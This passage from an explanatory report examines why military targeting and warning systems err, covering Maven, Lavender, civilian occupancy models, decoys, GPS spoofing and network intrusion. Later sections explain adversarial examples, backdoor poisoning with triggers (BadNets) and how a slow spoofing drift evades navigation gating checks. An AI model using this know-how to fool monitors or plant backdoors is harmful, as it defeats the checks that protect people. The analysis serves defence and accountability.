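How the scenario got into the live system is less certain. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion and says that test software for NORAD's computers somehow transferred its simulated attack to the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that NORAD afterwards moved its testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million.

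The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more errors during tests, on consecutive days in March 1980. In one, a radar's software classified a simulated target as real. In the other, an operator in Australia set a switch incorrectly and sent out test data as real. Staff were already watching the tests and recognised both errors at once. All users had received 72 hours' notice of the second test.

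Brown found the November incident broadly reassuring because people had overridden a computer's mistake. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argued, according to the National Security Archive, that officials might have reacted more dangerously if the alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The officers in 1979 had good independent evidence and were not in the middle of a war, so their success is weaker evidence of what a targeting staff would do without either advantage.

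### Recognition software in unfamiliar conditions

Like the Patriot, image-recognition software can fail when it is used in conditions its designers did not have in mind. Engineers use the term "domain shift" for a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is used. A model learns from labelled pictures which visual patterns tend to go with the label "tank", and some of those patterns may come from the surroundings. If nearly all the tanks in the training pictures stood on sand, the model may have learned how a tank contrasts with sand. Snow changes that contrast and covers part of the tank's outline. A new camera, a different angle or an unfamiliar model of tank can cause similar errors.

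In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that Maven's algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when American forces began using the system to support Ukraine in 2022. The Americans collected more satellite images and asked technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight. After retraining on pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, the software started to find targets. Retraining can evidently help a great deal, but it depends on examples from the new conditions, which the army had to gather after the war began.

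A later attempt to move Maven's algorithms onto drones had less success. Developers trained the algorithms on a large collection of images of Chinese ships, and in demonstrations they could sometimes recognise a destroyer, but Manson reports that automatic target recognition had not been successful on these drones. Domain shift was part of the problem, but the algorithms also arrived late and were hard to fit into different manufacturers' systems.

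The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy date from 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, citing Bloomberg, reports that soldiers using various kinds of imagery correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time. Maven was correct about 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in snow. The article gives no figure for soldiers in snow, so we can't tell how much of Maven's drop came from the software and how much from images that people would also find hard to read.

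These figures appear to be hit rates, the share of real tanks identified as tanks. They do not measure how often Maven mistook other objects for tanks, the error that endangers the people inside those objects. In the earlier example, 10 of a district's 1,000 objects are targets and the software wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Raising the hit rate from 60 per cent to the soldiers' 84 per cent would increase the share of correct flags only from 11 to about 15 per cent. Keeping the hit rate at 60 per cent but cutting the false alarm rate to 1 per cent would increase that share to 38 per cent.

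Image recognition has advanced quickly since 2024, so the old numbers should not be taken as Maven's present accuracy. Comparable results for 2025 or 2026 do not appear to be public, but officials have released other measures. Vice Admiral Whitworth, the geospatial agency's director, told Defense One (2025) that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80 per cent. He attributed this partly to more accurate models, but a shorter delay does not itself measure accuracy. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has set formal evaluation criteria and accredited two image-recognition models, one of them within Maven. Accreditation is a good sign, but an analyst cannot learn from it how often a model is right in snow.

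Outside assessments are more sceptical. In *Artificial Intelligence And War*, Kuntz (2025) argues that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. The Modern War Institute (2026), based at the US Military Academy, observes that algorithms can search more material than people can, but not necessarily more accurately. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate. However, civilian deaths also depend on where and how often a force strikes, so they cannot replace a test of how well a system recognises targets.

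An average can also hide how software and people complement each other. Manson told Hendrix about an early trial of Maven in Somalia, where the software examined each frame of drone video separately. The marks around objects flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using it. After some adjustment, the same project produced an algorithm that spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. A 60 per cent detector may still be worth having if it finds things people miss and someone checks what it finds.

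### Why a model can stay confident when it is wrong

Lower accuracy in snow would be less dangerous if the model's confidence also fell, because reviewers could then look harder at the doubtful cases. But a confidence score often only compares the available categories with one another, and does not measure whether the image resembles anything in the model's training data.

As an invented example, take a program that separates tanks from trucks by how much warmer they are than the ground. In its training images, trucks were typically 10 degrees warmer and tanks 20. The program has learned to calculate:

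score = 0.6 × (temperature difference − 15)

probability of a tank = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

A typical tank scores 3, which the second formula converts to a probability of 95 per cent. A typical truck scores −3, or 5 per cent. Then snow makes the ground 15 degrees colder while the vehicles stay at the same temperature. A typical truck is now 25 degrees warmer than the ground and scores 6, so the program classifies it as a tank with 99.8 per cent confidence, compared with 95 per cent for a typical tank in training.

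A temperature difference of 40 degrees, far outside anything in the training images, would produce a confidence above 99.999 per cent, because under the formula, if 20 degrees suggests a tank, 40 degrees suggests one even more strongly. Modern image models combine many features in more complicated ways, but a lot of them end with a similar calculation. An unfamiliar image can fall far on the wrong side of the boundary and get a high score. It may also fall near the boundary and get a suitably low score, so confidence can still be useful in new conditions, but it is hard to know when to trust it.

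A missing category can have the same effect. If the program can classify objects only as tanks or trucks, its two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent even when the camera is pointing at a combine harvester. An "unknown" category helps only to the extent that the model learns when to use it, and its training examples cannot include every unfamiliar object.

Rescaling the scores against held-out examples does not solve this if those examples come from the same summer as the training images, because it corrects the scores only for summer conditions. Engineers can add a test that flags images unlike the training set, but an image may look familiar and still receive the wrong label. A more direct check is to measure accuracy on new images from the place where the software is being used. Someone must then find out what the objects in those images were without relying on the software's labels.

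## System bias: errors built into data, records and thresholds

System bias is an error in a system's data, records, categories or thresholds that produces the same wrong answer whenever the same case comes up. The error remains until somebody changes it, whereas a blurred image caused by spray on a camera lens clears when the spray dries. System bias also differs from random error, such as electrical noise in a radar, which pushes some readings up and others down.

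System bias is easy to confuse with prejudice, which is only one of its sources. Human Rights Watch (2024), which assessed four digital tools that the Israeli military has used in Gaza, warns that software can reproduce the prejudices of its programmers and their society. If officials define "terrorist group" so broadly that it includes human rights organisations, and engineers use that definition to choose training examples, the software will repeat it. A surveyor's mistake can also create system bias, even when no one involved is prejudiced.

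Human Rights Watch lists automation bias among the limitations of the same tools, although it is a fault in how people rely on them. If a database lists a clinic as a barracks, a reviewer with automation bias will accept the entry without looking for other evidence that might reveal the mistake.

### Why more data may not help

Imagine a drone that locates buildings by matching its video to a digital map, and a map that shows the whole town 50 metres too far east. Each measurement also has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 metres. Averaging several measurements reduces the random error but leaves the map's error unchanged:

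typical error = √(50² + 20² ÷ number of measurements)

The typical error is 54 metres with one measurement and 50 metres with 100. The software has no information about the map's error, so its stated margin falls from 20 metres to 2. To the drone's crew, the position looks ten times more precise, but it is almost as wrong as before. One measurement of a different kind, such as a soldier's GPS reading at the door, would help more than another thousand from the drone.

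Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) warns that a fault in an AI model would recur at every node that runs the model. Engineers who find the fault can correct every copy at once, but agreement among the copies gives them no reason to look for it.

### People missing from the training data

The most detailed public account of such errors in targeting is *Lavender*, by the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), about an Israeli intelligence tool of the same name. It draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described a program that scores nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group. The Israeli military disputes much of what the officers said.

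Human Rights Watch found a description of a similar program in a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The organization believes the program was either Lavender or a tool with the same underlying technology. It used positive-unlabelled learning, in which engineers supply a set of people they believe to be militants and a much larger set of people about whom they have made no judgement. The program then searches the larger set for people who resemble those in the smaller one.

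A weakness of this method is that the data contain no confirmed civilians. A police officer or a militant's cousin may phone some of the same numbers as a militant, but the program has no examples to show that such people can be civilians. Abraham's sources said the people Lavender wrongly marked included police officers, militants' relatives, and residents who shared an operative's name and nickname.

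The known militants used as examples may also have been unrepresentative. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. If so, most of the examples were probably better-known figures, although the program's main wartime task was to find junior operatives.

Domain shift may add to the problem, because peacetime data can mislead in a war. According to Human Rights Watch, a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who led Unit 8200, suggested that repeatedly changing phones or addresses could add to suspicion. Such changes might help identify militants in peacetime. But +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, cites a UN figure of 1.7 million people displaced within Gaza since the war began, all of whom had recently changed address. Human Rights Watch could not establish which signs Lavender uses.

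### Missing categories

A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists told Abraham that the scientists used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, such as civil-defence workers, with no separate category to distinguish civilian employees from fighters. The source said this made the program more likely to pick out civilians, because it had learned to treat some civilian communication patterns as signs of militancy. Collecting more records of civil-defence workers' calls would have made this worse.

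Another of Abraham's sources doubted that the category of "operative" had any clear limits, and questioned whether it included someone who helped Hamas without a salary or someone who had left years ago. Software can only apply an answer that someone has already given, either deliberately or through the choice of examples.

Vehicles raise the same problem. In a hypothetical case from Small Wars Journal, a coalition partner operates a T-72, a Soviet-designed tank. If all the T-72s in a model's training data were the enemy's, the model may label this one hostile with 89 per cent confidence. The case is plausible, since both Russia and Ukraine use T-72s. The model could recognise the type of tank perfectly and still be wrong about whose side it is on. Engineers could reduce the risk by labelling type and allegiance separately.

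A menu of building labels can fail in the same way. If it offers only "depot", "barracks" and "command post", an analyst who sees a school must choose a wrong label or leave the building out. Leaving it out may be just as dangerous, because nobody will then add it to a no-strike list.

### Records that nobody updates

An accurate record can become wrong if nobody updates it, as happened with the school at Minab. Records about people can go out of date within days. B. told Abraham that most of Lavender's errors arose when a Hamas operative gave his phone to a son, an older brother or somebody unconnected with him. The system still linked the phone to the operative, and the military bombed the new user at home with his family.

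As with the track that switched to the bakery van, new signals then only locate the wrong man more accurately. Only evidence about who is holding the phone, such as a recognisable voice on a call, would expose the mistake.

Information about a target's whereabouts goes out of date even faster. In one case that a source described to Abraham, intelligence staff learned that a target was at home at eight in the evening. The air force bombed the house at three in the morning. By then he had moved elsewhere with his family, but two other families were in the building.

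### Who sets the threshold

Human Rights Watch reports that officers set the Lavender score above which the military could mark someone for attack. A source quoted in a *Guardian* report, reproduced by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said that the system generated 37,000 potential targets at its peak. The source added that the number kept changing because "it depends on where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When officers defined the term more broadly, the list filled up with police and civil-defence workers. B. told Abraham that his superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that on days when nobody had a high enough score, officers attacked people with lower ones.

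An invented example shows how lowering a threshold can add errors without any change to the software. Suppose 20,000 people score 80 or more, and 90 per cent of them are militants. Another 10,000 score between 70 and 79, and 60 per cent of them are militants. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 makes the list 50 per cent longer but triples the number of people wrongly on it, from 2,000 to 6,000. The share of correct names falls from 90 to 80 per cent.

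Abraham's sources put Lavender's accuracy at 90 per cent. About two weeks into the war, they said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. The staff concluded that 90 per cent belonged to Hamas, and the military then approved general use of the lists. The figure is therefore the share of selected people who were correctly identified, not the share of militants the program found. If it held for the whole list of 37,000, about 3,700 people on it were not militants.

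The sample was large enough to keep random error small. With 300 names, for instance, the 95 per cent range would run from about 87 to 93 per cent. But that range would not show a system bias in the check. If the checkers counted civil-defence workers as operatives, or relied on the same phone records as Lavender, they would have confirmed some of Lavender's mistakes. Abraham does not report what evidence they used. The result also applied only to the threshold in force at the time, which B. says officers later lowered.

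The sources said that after the approval, officers no longer had to examine why Lavender had selected a junior militant. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, to check that the target was a man. The military assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check could remove wrongly listed women but not wrongly listed men. At 20 seconds a name, one person could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

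### The military's account

The Israeli military rejects this description. In a statement first published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) calls Lavender a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. The IDF's procedures require a trained analyst, who may not rely on Lavender alone, to identify each target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the target before an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF says the tools make intelligence work more precise and less prone to error.

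The Gospel, or Habsora, flags buildings and other structures. The IDF describes it as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to research, and says the analyst must independently examine the basis of each suggestion. The sources in +972 Magazine's 2023 investigation said it generated targets almost automatically. Neither account gives a measured accuracy for the Gospel.

The two sides' accounts conflict less than their language suggests. A database that cross-references intelligence can also contain scores, and officers can spend 20 seconds on a name even when a rule requires independent examination. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the accounts, but they contradict each other on one point. The sources say that the military gave permission to adopt Lavender's selections without examining the intelligence behind them, while the IDF says that its regulations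 do not allow this.

The Unit 8200 presentation partly supports the sources' account, since it describes a program that rates people, which an ordinary database does not do. But Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that most public information about these systems comes from +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, and six anonymous officers cannot show how every unit worked. The IDF has records that could settle much of this, including past thresholds and the time analysts spent on each name. Its statement includes neither, nor does it give an error rate.

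Evidence from 2025 bears on the question only indirectly. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the *Guardian*, reports figures from a classified Israeli database. In May 2025 the database listed about 8,900 militants as dead or probably dead, while Gaza's Health Ministry counted 53,000 deaths in all. The journalists calculated the 83 per cent from these two numbers, but the database omits fighters the military could not identify by name, and the ministry's total may also be too low. The military did not dispute the findings at first, but three weeks later it called the figures incorrect.

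This percentage is not an error rate for Lavender, because many civilians died beside a correctly identified target or in attacks that had nothing to do with the program. The investigation reveals more about how the military checked its results. Earlier counts of dead militants relied largely on officers' reports. One battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 dead people as terrorists, although one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. A military that tested its target lists against reports like these would conclude that the lists were nearly always right.

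According to Abraham's sources, the military often did not check who had died in strikes on junior militants. In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to find out. In this war they skipped that step for low-ranking targets to save time, and so lost their best chance of discovering a repeated error. The military told +972 Magazine that its counts do use bomb damage assessments and other sources.

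### Estimating how many civilians are in a building

Before approving a strike, the military also had to estimate how many civilians it would kill. Abraham's sources said that intelligence staff used to spend a lot of time finding out who was in a house. After October 2023, software took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the proportion of the neighbourhood's residents who appeared to have left. In a half-empty neighbourhood, a house with ten residents counted as five people. Nobody watched the house to check the estimate, and some estimates were not whole numbers.

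A *New York Times* investigation, carried by Country News as a wire report, similarly concluded that the Israeli military often used "a crude statistical model" that depended mainly on estimates of phone use. Human Rights Watch describes a related system that divided Gaza into 620 areas and used signals from phone masts to monitor how many people had left each area. A phone's connection to a mast gives only a rough location. Israel had also cut Gaza's power lines, and bombing had damaged the phone network. In this data, a family whose phones have run out of battery looks the same as a family that has left, so the error tends to make an area seem emptier than it is.

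The starting population figures may have been wrong as well. Human Rights Watch found figures for the 620 areas in the source code of the military's evacuation website. They were consistent with a ten-year-old census, but Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used them for. A population that grows by 2.5 per cent a year is 28 per cent larger after ten years.

An occupancy figure that is correct for an area can be badly wrong for a single building. In an invented neighbourhood of 100 houses with ten residents each, 500 of the 1,000 residents have left and the other 500 have moved in with relatives and neighbours in the 20 sturdiest houses. The average across the neighbourhood is five people per house, but those 20 houses hold an average of 25 each and the other 80 are empty.

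| Houses | Estimated people in each | Actual people in each | Estimated total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 empty houses | 5 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 20 crowded houses | 5 | 25 | 100 | 500 |
| All 100 houses | 5 on average | 5 on average | 500 | 500 |

The model's total for the neighbourhood is exactly right, but its estimate for every house is wrong. Abraham's sources said that the military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Under that limit, the military would allow an attack on a crowded house if it estimated that five people were inside, but not if it counted 25.

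The errors would also not cancel out over many attacks, because the military did not choose houses at random. Another tool, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered a family home. People go home to occupied houses, so the attacks would fall mostly on the 20 crowded houses, and the model would underestimate the number of people inside nearly every time. One of Abraham's sources recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

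The sources in +972 Magazine's earlier investigation had sounded far more certain. One said that the military knew exactly how many civilians an attack on any home would kill. Perhaps practice varied between units or changed over time. Perhaps, too, every target file contained a number, and officers who saw only the file took that number as fact. The IDF maintains that it assesses each strike individually, using all reasonably available information. In remarks to the *New York Times* that Abraham quotes, General Udi Ben Muha said that the system for monitoring the evacuation was not perfect but gave officers what they needed to make a decision.

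### Responsibility for a policy choice

Someone has to decide how many wrongly listed people are acceptable, because software cannot work that out from data. In Abraham's account, the important changes were decisions of this kind. Lavender had been an auxiliary tool until the military approved its lists for general use. Later, partly under American pressure, the military stopped producing junior targets in bulk for attacks on homes. Abraham reports no new version of the software on either occasion, which is good evidence that the level of error commanders would accept mattered more than the program. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published in mid-2024 by a British defence institute, similarly judged that the military had used these tools more for speed than for accuracy.

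The history of the Gospel supports the same view. By the military's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war were "power targets", which include residential towers and public buildings. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that in earlier campaigns his unit had to look for high-rises where half a floor had some link to Hamas. A program could identify that half-floor correctly, but people decided that it made the whole tower a target. A senior air force officer told reporters that all the attacks had a legitimate military target.

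The policy depended on the software. Officers who had to investigate each person by hand could handle a few dozen senior commanders, but they could not have built a list of 37,000. The legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with a system that produces 50 a day. Armies have often attacked less than the law allowed simply because they lacked the capacity, and faster software removes that limit. Shereshevsky thinks it is still an open question whether there would be much less destruction without such systems.

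Some officers defended the reliance on Lavender. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism far more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another source argued that there is no time in a war to investigate every junior militant, so some mistakes have to be accepted. Human investigators do make errors too, and grief can affect their judgement. But showing that Lavender does better would require comparing its errors with those of people doing the same job, and neither the sources nor the military has offered such a comparison. Even if Lavender did judge better than a soldier, that would not justify lowering the threshold on a day with few targets.

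Responsibility for such an error depends on who could have known about it and changed it. The engineers who counted civil-defence workers as militants are responsible for that choice, and for telling commanders what the accuracy figure covered. A commander who accepts a known error rate of 10 per cent cannot call the resulting deaths a malfunction. Junior officers may also have more power than their rank suggests. One told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Unless the system records who changed a list or a threshold, and when, an investigator will struggle to tell such a decision from a technical fault.

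## Deception by cyber and electronic means, and the defences against it

Cyber misinterpretation is a false battlefield picture that an enemy creates by manipulating signals, data or software. It can occur even when all the sensors are working and the operator reads the screen correctly. If a change to a threshold can't be traced to a particular officer, nobody can tell whether an enemy made it.

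Jamming drowns out a signal and so removes information, while theft copies information and leaves the original unchanged. The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, DOT&E, found that fairly simple cyberattacks by radio caused critical disruptions to missions during its assessments in fiscal year 2023. A unit that loses its data in this way will usually notice and can slow down or switch to another source, but a unit that receives false data gets no such warning. An enemy can also combine jamming with deception, for instance by jamming an accurate sensor so that the staff have to rely on one that is being deceived.

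### Decoys

The oldest method is the physical decoy, which needs no computer. A wooden or inflatable launcher looks like a real one from the air, so a drone's camera records it accurately, an analyst or a program labels it a launcher, and an ordinary symbol appears on the map. The operator sees no sign of a problem at first, but may have doubts later if the decoy never moves, or if it burns without any ammunition exploding.

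John Hudson of the *Washington Post* reported in August 2022 that Ukraine had built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, and that Russian drones had passed the copies' locations to ships in the Black Sea. Ukrainian officials said that the copies had drawn at least ten cruise missiles in a few weeks. Those officials had an interest in the story being believed, but an American diplomat also said that Russia had claimed to have hit more of the launchers than the United States had sent. A staff that counts destroyed decoys as destroyed launchers will also underestimate the enemy's strength.

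The usual defence is to compare sensors that rely on different physical effects. Suppose half the launcher-shaped objects in an area are decoys, and a camera flags decoys as often as real launchers. When the camera flags an object, the probability that it is real is still 50 per cent, however sharp the image. If a heat sensor responds to 80 per cent of real launchers and 20 per cent of decoys, a response raises that probability to 80 per cent.

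The builder can then put a heater in the decoy. If the heat sensor now responds to decoys and launchers equally often, the probability drops back to 50 per cent. Two sensors that make independent mistakes in ordinary use can make the same mistake when someone designs a decoy to fool both. Fusion software that relies on error rates from peacetime tests will overstate the probability that such a decoy is a launcher. Checking for something harder to imitate, such as a crew's movements over several days, takes drones and time.

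### False positions and identities

Ships, aircraft and friendly vehicles appear on the operator's map by broadcasting their identity and position. An enemy can falsify this information by sending reports in a ship's name, or by spoofing the satellite signals that the ship uses to find its position (spoofing means feeding a sensor or network false signals that look genuine). In both cases, the operator sees a normal track in the wrong place.

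In June 2021, the public ship-tracking system showed a British destroyer, HMS Defender, and a Dutch frigate leaving Odesa at night and sailing to within about two nautical miles of the entrance to Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. H I Sutton, writing for USNI News, found that live webcams showed both ships still in port at Odesa. The webcams could disprove the reported tracks because they did not depend on the ships' broadcasts, whereas a second tracking website would probably have repeated the false reports. Nobody has established publicly who sent those reports.

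Authenticated links are the standard defence against false reports. The sender attaches a digital signature, which lets the receiver check who sent a message and whether anybody has altered it. The ship-tracking system has no such check. However, a signature does not show that a report is accurate. A vehicle misled by a false satellite signal will sign and send the wrong position, and an enemy can send signed false reports from a captured radio until somebody cancels its keys. A force also cannot ignore every unsigned report, because fishing boats and airliners do not sign theirs, and removing them from the map would endanger them.

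Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas at Austin showed in 2013 how spoofing can lead a competent crew to steer off course. With the captain's agreement, they fed false satellite signals to a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. No alarm went off. The navigation display falsely showed the yacht drifting slightly off course, so the crew corrected it, and each correction took the yacht further from its intended route. The electronic chart showed a straight line even though the yacht's wake curved, and the yacht ended up on a parallel track hundreds of metres away.

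### Why a slow drift can pass the test

A common check that navigation software runs on satellite readings works much better against sudden changes than gradual ones. Suppose a truck's software updates its position once a second with a Kalman filter, and the filter's prediction and the satellite reading each have a variance of 100 m². Each correction then moves the estimate halfway from the prediction to the reading. The gating rule described earlier divides the squared gap between the two by their combined variance (here 200 m²) and rejects the reading if the result is above 6.6, so it accepts readings within about 36 m of the prediction.

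If a false signal suddenly shifts the reading by 200 m, the software rejects it:

200² ÷ 200 = 200

If the false signal instead moves away by 1 m every second, the estimate follows it, and the gap settles at 2 m:

2² ÷ 200 = 0.02

Every reading passes because the rule compares it with a prediction that earlier false readings have already shifted. After 200 seconds the estimate is 199 m from the truck, almost as far as the jump would have put it.

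Averaging the gaps over time would eventually expose the drift, since random errors cancel out and a steady 2 m offset does not. But the average would take roughly five and a half minutes to stand out at the 99 per cent level, by which time the position would be about 330 m wrong.

Even the jump may eventually succeed, because the software has to widen its margin of error while it rejects readings. In this example it adds 50 to the variance every second, and after about two minutes the margin is wide enough to accept a reading 200 m away. The software has to raise an alarm when it rejects readings, and somebody has to act on that alarm before then.

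A second sensor does more than a cleverer test on the first one. Suppose the truck also counts the turns of its wheels, which no radio signal can alter, and this measures distance with an error of 1 per cent. The truck starts from a known point and drives along a straight road at 15 m a second. The software compares the two distances, using the same cut-off of 6.6. Leaving random noise aside, the results are:

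| Change in the satellite reading | Satellite check alone | Comparison with the wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump of 200 m | Rejected at once | Detected at once |
| Drift of 1 m a second | Accepted; 199 m wrong after 200 seconds | Detected after 28 seconds, at 28 m |
| Drift of 0.3 m a second | Accepted; 60 m wrong after 200 seconds | Not detected |

The slowest drift goes undetected because it stays within the wheel sensor's own error, which also grows with distance. Slipping on mud adds to that error. When two sensors disagree, the software can detect that one is wrong but may not be able to identify which.

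The US Army has built vehicle navigation along these lines. Inside GNSS's *U.S. Army Taking a Layered Approach to PNT* describes systems that check satellite signals against motion sensors, wheel-speed sensors and miniature atomic clocks. DOT&E's *Mounted Assured, Positioning, Navigation, and Timing System (MAPS)* reports that one of them outperformed older equipment in a 2021 test with soldiers where GPS was degraded or unavailable. This is good evidence that the system works when signals are missing, but less direct evidence that it works when they are false. The Army tested a second version in February 2024, but DOT&E classified its assessment.

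More recent public results come from manufacturers. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that Focal Point Positioning, a British company, tested its software against real spoofing signals in Norway in September 2025, and that it suppressed them and kept tracking the authentic satellites. The company published the results itself, but they are still useful because the signals were transmitted in the open air, where reflections and interference make the task harder than in a laboratory.

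### Images made to mislead software

The use of decoys and false positions has been documented in the field, while the evidence on adversarial examples, which are images crafted to mislead recognition software, comes mostly from laboratories.

Small changes can fool such software because their effects add up. Suppose the earlier program that distinguishes tanks from trucks now calculates its score from 10,000 pixels. A truck scores −3, which means a 5 per cent probability of being a tank. If someone changes every pixel so that each raises the score by just 0.0006, the total rises by 6 to +3, and the program gives a 95 per cent probability that the truck is a tank. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by 0.06. This is why a model can work well despite dust or a noisy camera and still fail against a deliberate pattern.

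*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) showed that the effect works on a solid object. The researchers 3D-printed a toy turtle with a pattern on its shell and photographed it from many angles. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 per cent of the photographs and a turtle in 2 per cent. A person could plainly see that it was a turtle, so a reviewer would have caught the mistake by looking at the photograph, but not by reading only the label "rifle". However, the researchers could examine the classifier and photographed the turtle at close range, whereas an enemy may not have the model and has to contend with distance and weather.

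A field trial suggests that people can fool recognition software without any of this. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to approach a detection system trained to recognise people from footage of Marines walking. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of them. In effect, the Marines deliberately created a domain shift by moving in ways the training data did not include. The error was an omission, so the operator would have seen an empty field.

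Engineers can add altered images to the training set, which makes a model more resistant to similar alterations but not necessarily to others. Small Wars Journal recommends that defence contracts require accuracy to be measured under attack as well as on ordinary test images. That would at least stop suppliers from optimising only for the easier figure. A radar or heat sensor could also help, since a pattern on a surface does not change an object's size or temperature.

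### Poisoned training data

An enemy can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it. In an attack known as poisoning, the enemy inserts misleading examples into the training data so that the model learns to make errors. These errors look much like accidental system bias, but they are deliberate. They can also stay hidden until a particular mark, known as a trigger, appears in an image.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this in *BadNets* (2017). They poisoned a program that read American road signs so that, when stop signs carried a particular sticker, it mistook more than 90 per cent of them for speed-limit signs. On ordinary signs it was about as accurate as an unpoisoned program, so an engineer who tested it on thousands of normal photographs would have approved it, and months of good results would have given its users reason to trust it. After the researchers retrained the poisoned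 program on Swedish signs, the sticker still reduced its accuracy by 25 per cent on average. This result is relevant to armies that adapt a bought or borrowed model to their own task.

No confirmed case of a poisoned military targeting model appears to be public, perhaps because such a case would be hard to recognise and a government would have little reason to announce it. An enemy could also poison a model without access to its developers. When the Americans retrained Maven on fresh images of Russian tanks, the images showed scenes that the Russian army had arranged. If analysts label decoys as tanks and engineers train the model on those labels, one successful deception can carry over into the next version of the software.

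The main defence is provenance, a record of where each piece of training data came from and who has handled or labelled it. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that a supplier unable to show this should get no money to field its system, however well the system performs. The record is most useful after someone discovers a problem, because engineers can then remove everything from the suspect source and retrain the model. It is less useful for finding the problem, since a photograph of a decoy from a trusted drone can have perfect provenance and the wrong label. A full record may not exist for a model built on large collections of public data.

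### Intruders in the network

An intruder who reaches the network can change the data directly, without deceiving the sensors, by moving a track, altering a target record or deleting a clinic from a no-strike list. If the intruder also controls what the operator sees, the operator may notice nothing.

The best-documented example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at the Natanz uranium enrichment plant in Iran. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the control system while it interfered with the machines, so the engineers' screens showed the plant running normally. Ralph Langner, who analysed the code, explains this in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). Readings from instruments wired separately from the control system could have contradicted the screens, much as satellite data contradicted NORAD's screens in 1979.

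Access control limits what an intruder can reach. Older defences put most of the protection at the network's edge. In its fiscal 2022 assessments, DOT&E found that advanced attackers readily evade such defences, as do the Pentagon's own red teams, which imitate an enemy. It recommended a "zero trust" approach, which assumes that an enemy is already inside and strictly controls access to the data. DOT&E judged that even a partial version could help if well-trained defenders supported it. But access control cannot distinguish an authorised officer from somebody using that officer's stolen password, or stop an authorised officer who has changed sides.

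Anomaly alarms are meant to catch such people by flagging unusual behaviour. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that red teams from the US government's cybersecurity agency gained control over much of the network at two civilian organisations, only one of which detected and contained the initial intrusion. Results from two such organisations cannot give a failure rate for military networks, but they show that the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that a network has not been breached.

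### The Army's memo on NGC2

An internal US Army memo of 5 September 2025 described several of these weaknesses in Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a system under development that is meant to give soldiers and commanders a shared battlefield picture. The defence company Anduril leads the team behind the prototype, with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. Breaking Defense first reported the memo. Reuters also saw it, and BNN Bloomberg carried the Reuters story as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (2025).

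Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in a memo, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three more each had over 200 that still needed assessment. The memo concluded that an enemy might well gain lasting, undetected access, and that the Army should treat the system as a "very high risk".

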